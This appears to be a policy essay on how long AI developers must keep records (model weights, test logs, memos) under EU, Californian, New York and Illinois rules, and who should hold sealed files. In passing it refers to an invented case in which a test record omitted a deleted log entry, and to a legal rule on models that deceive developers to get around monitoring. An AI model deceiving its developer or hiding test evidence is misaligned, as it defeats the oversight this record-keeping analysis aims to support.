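Some records are dangerous because they explain how to do harm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The problem lies in the mathematics behind those methods, so it is as old as the methods themselves. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of their discoveries.

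This warning was useful despite its lack of detail. People who run computer systems can protect themselves without understanding the weaknesses, by switching to newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. But vague warnings can also cause alarm, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting ones had unsettled markets.

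The announcement is a poor record because it leaves out the exact timelines. Without them, a reader in 2060 could not work out how long each company waited before telling the government, or judge whether it should have told the public sooner. The companies may well be right to withhold the timelines now, but that does not justify destroying them.

Outsiders cannot check the December findings either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, because neither affected systems in use. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme. For subtler results like the one on AES, a computer-checked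 proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. A sealed file on the December findings should therefore include working code or a proof, not just a memo saying the weaknesses exist.

It is hard to say when such a file would be safe to open. Even after everyone has switched to the new standards, someone who copied encrypted messages in 2026 might use the method to read them, which could expose medical records or the names of informants decades later. But the companies pointed out that labs outside the United States are doing this research too. If others find the same weaknesses and publish them, keeping the file closed won't protect anyone.

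The weights of a model that found such weaknesses are even more dangerous, because a thief could use them to look for more weaknesses. If a developer cannot protect the weights, it may be better to destroy them and keep the rest of the record.

### Sealed files and independent custodians

All these objections are better reasons to delay disclosure than to destroy the evidence. A developer could deposit its full file on a model under seal at launch, with different opening dates for different parts. A fixed date works well for private information and staff memos, because the people concerned eventually retire and die, but it works badly for dangerous methods because nobody can predict when they will become harmless.

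For those, the developer could set review dates instead. On each date, the custodian (the body that holds the file and controls access to it) would have to open the file unless someone showed that it was still dangerous. If the people who wanted it opened had to prove that it was safe, they would nearly always fail, because they wouldn't know what was in it.

Readers would also need to know that nobody had altered the file. On the day of the deposit, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the whole file. Anyone who opened the file in 2060 could calculate the code again, and it would almost certainly differ if even one word had changed. This check works only if the method stays secure for decades. After the December announcement, leaving copies with several custodians would also be sensible, so that readers can compare them.

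The developer would be a poor custodian of its own record. Under the 1998 settlement, the tobacco companies could have taken their papers offline in 2010, according to California Healthline's *UCSF Receives $15M Grant to Post More Tobacco Industry Documents Online*. The $15 million grant helped UCSF maintain its own archive. Judge Kessler's ruling then made the companies keep publishing their litigation papers for fifteen years, as Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* notes. When that period ended in September 2021, the companies stopped maintaining their document websites and the Minnesota depository closed to the public, but UCSF still had its copy. Glantz recalls that British American Tobacco, which ran the Guildford depository itself, did its best to make the papers there hard to retrieve.

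UCSF succeeded partly because it had money and was willing to fight Brown & Williamson in court. A custodian of AI records would need both, along with much better security than a library that puts everything online. It would also need to receive the files while they still existed. UCSF could rescue papers from websites that were about to close, but it could not recover papers that the companies had already destroyed.

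## How long AI developers must keep their records now

A custodian can preserve only the files a developer hands over, so it matters how long developers must keep them. Several laws now set a retention period, the minimum time a company must keep a document. The longest fixed period for documents about a frontier model is ten years, and no law sets a clear period for records of why a developer released a model.

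### Ten years in Europe

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and the systems that use them. Developers can show that they meet its rules for models by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code written by independent experts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the rules for new models in August 2026, while developers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance.

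Measure 10.1 of the Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs the Code must write detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its safety measures, and its evaluations and their results, and keep them for at least ten years after it puts the model on the market. The measure requires descriptions and results but does not mention raw test logs. In the invented case from 2027, the developer might keep a long account of the simulated office test that left out the deleted log entry, and delete the test logs that would have revealed it.

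Under the same measure, developers are to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and justify some of their choices of method. This is the closest these rules come to requiring developers to keep a record of the reasons for their decisions, but the paragraph that contains it sets no retention period. The ten-year rule just before it seems to cover only the descriptions.

A regulator could argue that the ten years apply to both, because the developer has to be able to show its decisions to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and because, under its own terms, the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose of managing serious risks. But a company that had deleted the testers' memo after three years could reply that the drafters wrote "10 years" elsewhere and not there. The paragraph also doesn't mention dissent, and it lets a company leave the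 material scattered and compile it when the AI Office asks. That may work well in 2028, but by 2036 the people who know where everything is will probably have left.

For serious incidents, Measure 9.4 requires developers to keep documents for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. According to the Code, developers need to document relevant information before an incident happens, because by the time they learn of one, it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". This is also a good reason not to count the ten years from a model's release. Suppose a model released in 2026 is still running in a water plant in 2040 and causes an accident. The developer would have to keep its new file on the accident until at least 2045, but it could have deleted the model's evaluation results in 2036.

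Developers can delete old versions of documents even sooner. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), from AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires them to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model's launch. If a developer replaces a version in the ninth year, it can delete the old one a year later. Developers must also protect the documents from "unintended alterations", but the chapter doesn't require a digital fingerprint that would let later readers detect deliberate changes.

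High-risk systems under the AI Act include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. It must keep the system's automatically generated logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer. If a fault in a water plant makes people ill slowly, the logs from the day it began could be deleted before anyone sees a doctor.

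### Five years in American states

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't specify when the five years begin, but it is most naturally read as meaning the date of publication.

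This rule requires a developer to keep only what it redacted from a document it published. In the invented case, the developer published the overall score without mentioning the deletion or the memo. If no draft ever mentioned them, the developer redacted nothing, and the rule does not require it to keep anything. The omission might still violate SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban would not require the developer to preserve the memo.

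The developer might not have to report the deletion either. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which from 2027 will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents once a year. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, as are the summaries that large developers send the office about the risks of using their models internally. The exemption has no end date, so under the law's present wording a request for a report could still be refused in 2085.

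New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which became law in December 2025, at first went further. The original version, which appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years.

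New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's AI safety law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The transparency rules in the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer mention records of tests. They require developers to keep redacted information for five years, in almost the same words as California's law. The amended law also exempts reports on incidents and internal use from public disclosure.

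Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* highlights the cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The removal of the rule on keeping test results matters more for later readers. The original act would have required a developer that offered a model until 2034 to keep the results until 2039, in a form that let other people check them.

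It is also unclear whether New York can penalize a developer that deletes its unredacted files early. The amended act lists the violations for which the attorney general can seek a fine, such as failing to publish a document or report an incident, but the list does not include failing to keep redacted information. The act also says it gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, so a member of the public could not use it to get the files.

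The governor of Illinois signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. They must keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterward, but other redacted information for only five years.

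An audit report could be valuable to a later reader because it must describe any important departures from the rules and the reasons for them. However, the developer may stop the auditors from taking notes or from copying or keeping its materials. That makes leaks less likely but may leave the developer with the only copy of the evidence behind the report.

### What Congress might change

Congress is considering bills that could improve these rules or remove them. Members of both parties introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee.

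PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an unofficial summary of the bill, says developers would have to keep unredacted copies of their reports on new models and give copies to a federal official, the Under Secretary. This would put a copy outside the company, which none of the state laws guarantees. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

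In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would override state AI laws. If Congress did this without adding its own retention rule, the five-year minimums in California, New York and Illinois could disappear. Neither proposal changes what developers must keep unless it becomes law.

### A child born on the day of the launch

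Suppose a developer releases a model in California and Europe in November 2026, and a girl is born in California on the same day. The table shows the earliest dates the developer may delete its files under the rules.

| Date | Her age | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2031 | 5 | California's minimum ends for information that the developer cut from its launch documents |
| November 2036 | 10 | The EU Code's minimum ends for descriptions of evaluations and safety measures |
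| November 2044 | 18 | She becomes an adult |
| November 2046 | 20 | The usual deadline passes for her to sue in California over an injury she suffered as a child |

California generally gives people two years to sue over an injury, but for a child the two years begin at eighteen. The girl could sue on time and find that the developer had lawfully deleted its evaluation results ten years earlier. If the developer expected a lawsuit, it would normally have to preserve the relevant evidence, but it might not know that its model had hurt anyone.

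The woman born in 2060 is much worse off, because the ten-year minimum for a model from 2027 ends in 2037, twenty-three years before her birth. When she asks about the model in 2085, the developer will have been free to delete its descriptions for forty-eight years.

These periods are minimums, and a developer may keep its records for longer, even for a century. But companies often delete files on a schedule once the law allows it. European data protection law also prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, with an exception for archives in the public interest.

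The retention periods are short because lawmakers wrote the rules for regulators and the living public. Under the EU Code, developers prepare their descriptions so they can give them to the AI Office on request. California's legislature said it wanted to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". Ten years is a sensible period for supervising a product that its maker may replace within months, and it would be unfair to criticise the rules for not serving future generations when they were not meant to. But following them does not by itself fulfil any duty a developer might owe to people born later.

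Lawmakers require records to be kept longer when they know that harm appears slowly. European radiation rules require employers' records of a worker's exposure to be kept until the worker is, or would have been, seventy-five, and for at least thirty years after the work ends. American employers must generally keep records of workers' exposure to toxic substances for thirty years. Nobody knows whether the harms of AI will take as long to appear as cancer, but a flaw in a model used at a water plant could plausibly go unnoticed for that long.

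A duty to future people would need a retention period that depends on how long the model stays in use. If developers had to keep their records for twenty-five years after a model was last used, someone born on the last day of use would have time to grow up and ask about it. The developer of a model that ran in a water plant until 2080 would have to keep its records until 2105.

A developer may not know when people stop using its model, especially if it let anyone download the weights, so a fixed minimum retention period of, say, seventy-five years would be easier to enforce, with a review before anyone deleted the files. It would also make developers keep many records that nobody ever wanted. For most models, this would probably cost little compared with training, but keeping dangerous material secure for so long could be expensive.

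### What companies keep by choice

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers all the models it had released publicly and those it used significantly inside the company from then on. Anthropic also said it would interview each model before retiring it and keep the answers. Its reasons included that researchers can still learn from old models, and that retiring a model might matter morally if models have interests.

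Anthropic's promise to keep model weights and interviews with its models goes well beyond the law. It would let engineers in 2060 test an old model again if Anthropic were still in business and allowed them to. But the promise doesn't cover test logs or staff memos. The interviews are also weak evidence about a launch, because a model usually has no record of its own testing and little information about what the managers discussed. The promise would end if the company closed, which is when the weights would be most at risk.

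Companies usually leave old safety documents online. Anthropic has kept earlier versions of its safety framework on its website, and OpenAI left the first version of its framework online after replacing it in 2025. Readers need these old versions to find out what "critical" meant on a particular day. Developers that sign the EU Code must number each version of their framework and record how and why they changed it.

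However, the company keeps pages online by choice and can take them down at any time. In March 2025, a watchdog group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website safety commitments it had made to the Biden administration. Anthropic said it still stood by them and would make the page clearer. People could check what had been removed because outsiders save copies of public web pages, but they could not do this for a memo the company had never published.

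### When a company fails or is sold

A developer may not survive until its retention periods end. If another company buys it, the buyer will want the weights and the customers, but may have little interest in old memos that could only cause it trouble. In February 2026, for example, SpaceX bought xAI, the frontier developer that makes the Grok models.

New York's original act addressed part of this problem by making a buyer of all a developer's rights in a model take over the developer's duties under the act, including keeping the test results. The definitions in the amended act omit this rule. The amended act does require a large developer to file a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, so the state would know whom to ask for the records. But the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and does not have to include the location of the old records.

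Bankruptcy is harder, because there may be no buyer. The person winding up the company has to raise money for its creditors, and storing logs uses up that money. American bankruptcy law has a procedure for medical records when there isn't enough money to store them. The trustee must try to contact the patients, advertise for a year, and offer any unclaimed records to the relevant federal agencies before destroying them. This procedure doesn't cover test logs about an AI model, and future people who might need those logs could not respond to an advertisement now.

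The AI Act requires EU countries to make arrangements for the documents on a high-risk system if its provider goes bankrupt within the ten years it must keep them. Most non-EU developers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years. These rules are useful because they don't depend on the company surviving, but they don't require documents to be kept any longer than the other European minimums do.

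A copy is also worthless if nobody can open it. In 2018, American prosecutors obtained a copy of patient test results from Theranos, a blood-testing company that had made false claims about its technology. The copy was encrypted, and they could not open it. By then the company had dismantled the original system, and the company closed soon afterwards. Anyone who receives an AI developer's files should open them while the developer's staff can still help.

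### Who should hold the files

Someone other than the developer should therefore have a copy, but each of the obvious candidates has weaknesses.

| Custodian | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Understands the files and already guards the weights | Has reasons to delete them, and may fail or change hands |
| A regulator | Can demand the files and keep them secret | May want to hide its own mistakes, and a new government can close it |
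| A national archive | Has experience of keeping sealed papers for decades | Mostly takes the government's own records, and may not know how to run an old model |
| A university | Is independent of the developer and has researchers who would use the files | Has less money and weaker security, and a court can order it to hand files over |

Regulators already receive some of what later readers would need. Developers that sign the EU Code give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, but they have to hand over detailed descriptions of their evaluations only if the office asks. If it has not asked by 2036, it may never have a copy. A simple improvement would be to require developers to deposit these descriptions, the logs and the decision rationale at launch.

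The regulator would not be a good place to keep developers' records permanently, because governments sometimes close inconvenient offices, as Hungary did with its commissioner for future generations. In the United States, a federal agency may destroy its records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, and it must eventually transfer any file the schedule marks as permanent to the archive. The schedule would therefore determine whether AI records are kept permanently.

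A national archive is better suited to keeping files for sixty years, but it belongs to the same state as the regulator, so a group that used AI to seize power would control both. A university in another country could hold another copy of the less dangerous documents, as the University of California kept the tobacco papers after the companies stopped. Few universities could protect the weights of a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service, so sending weights there just to have another copy would be reckless.

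The weights may have to stay with the developer, or with a government agency that has similar security, while several custodians hold the documents. Someone would also need to pay for storing both after the developer no longer existed. New York will charge large developers to fund its AI office once its amended act takes effect in January 2027. A similar charge at launch could pay for an archive in advance, so that keeping the 2027 model's files would not depend on the company still making money in 2085.
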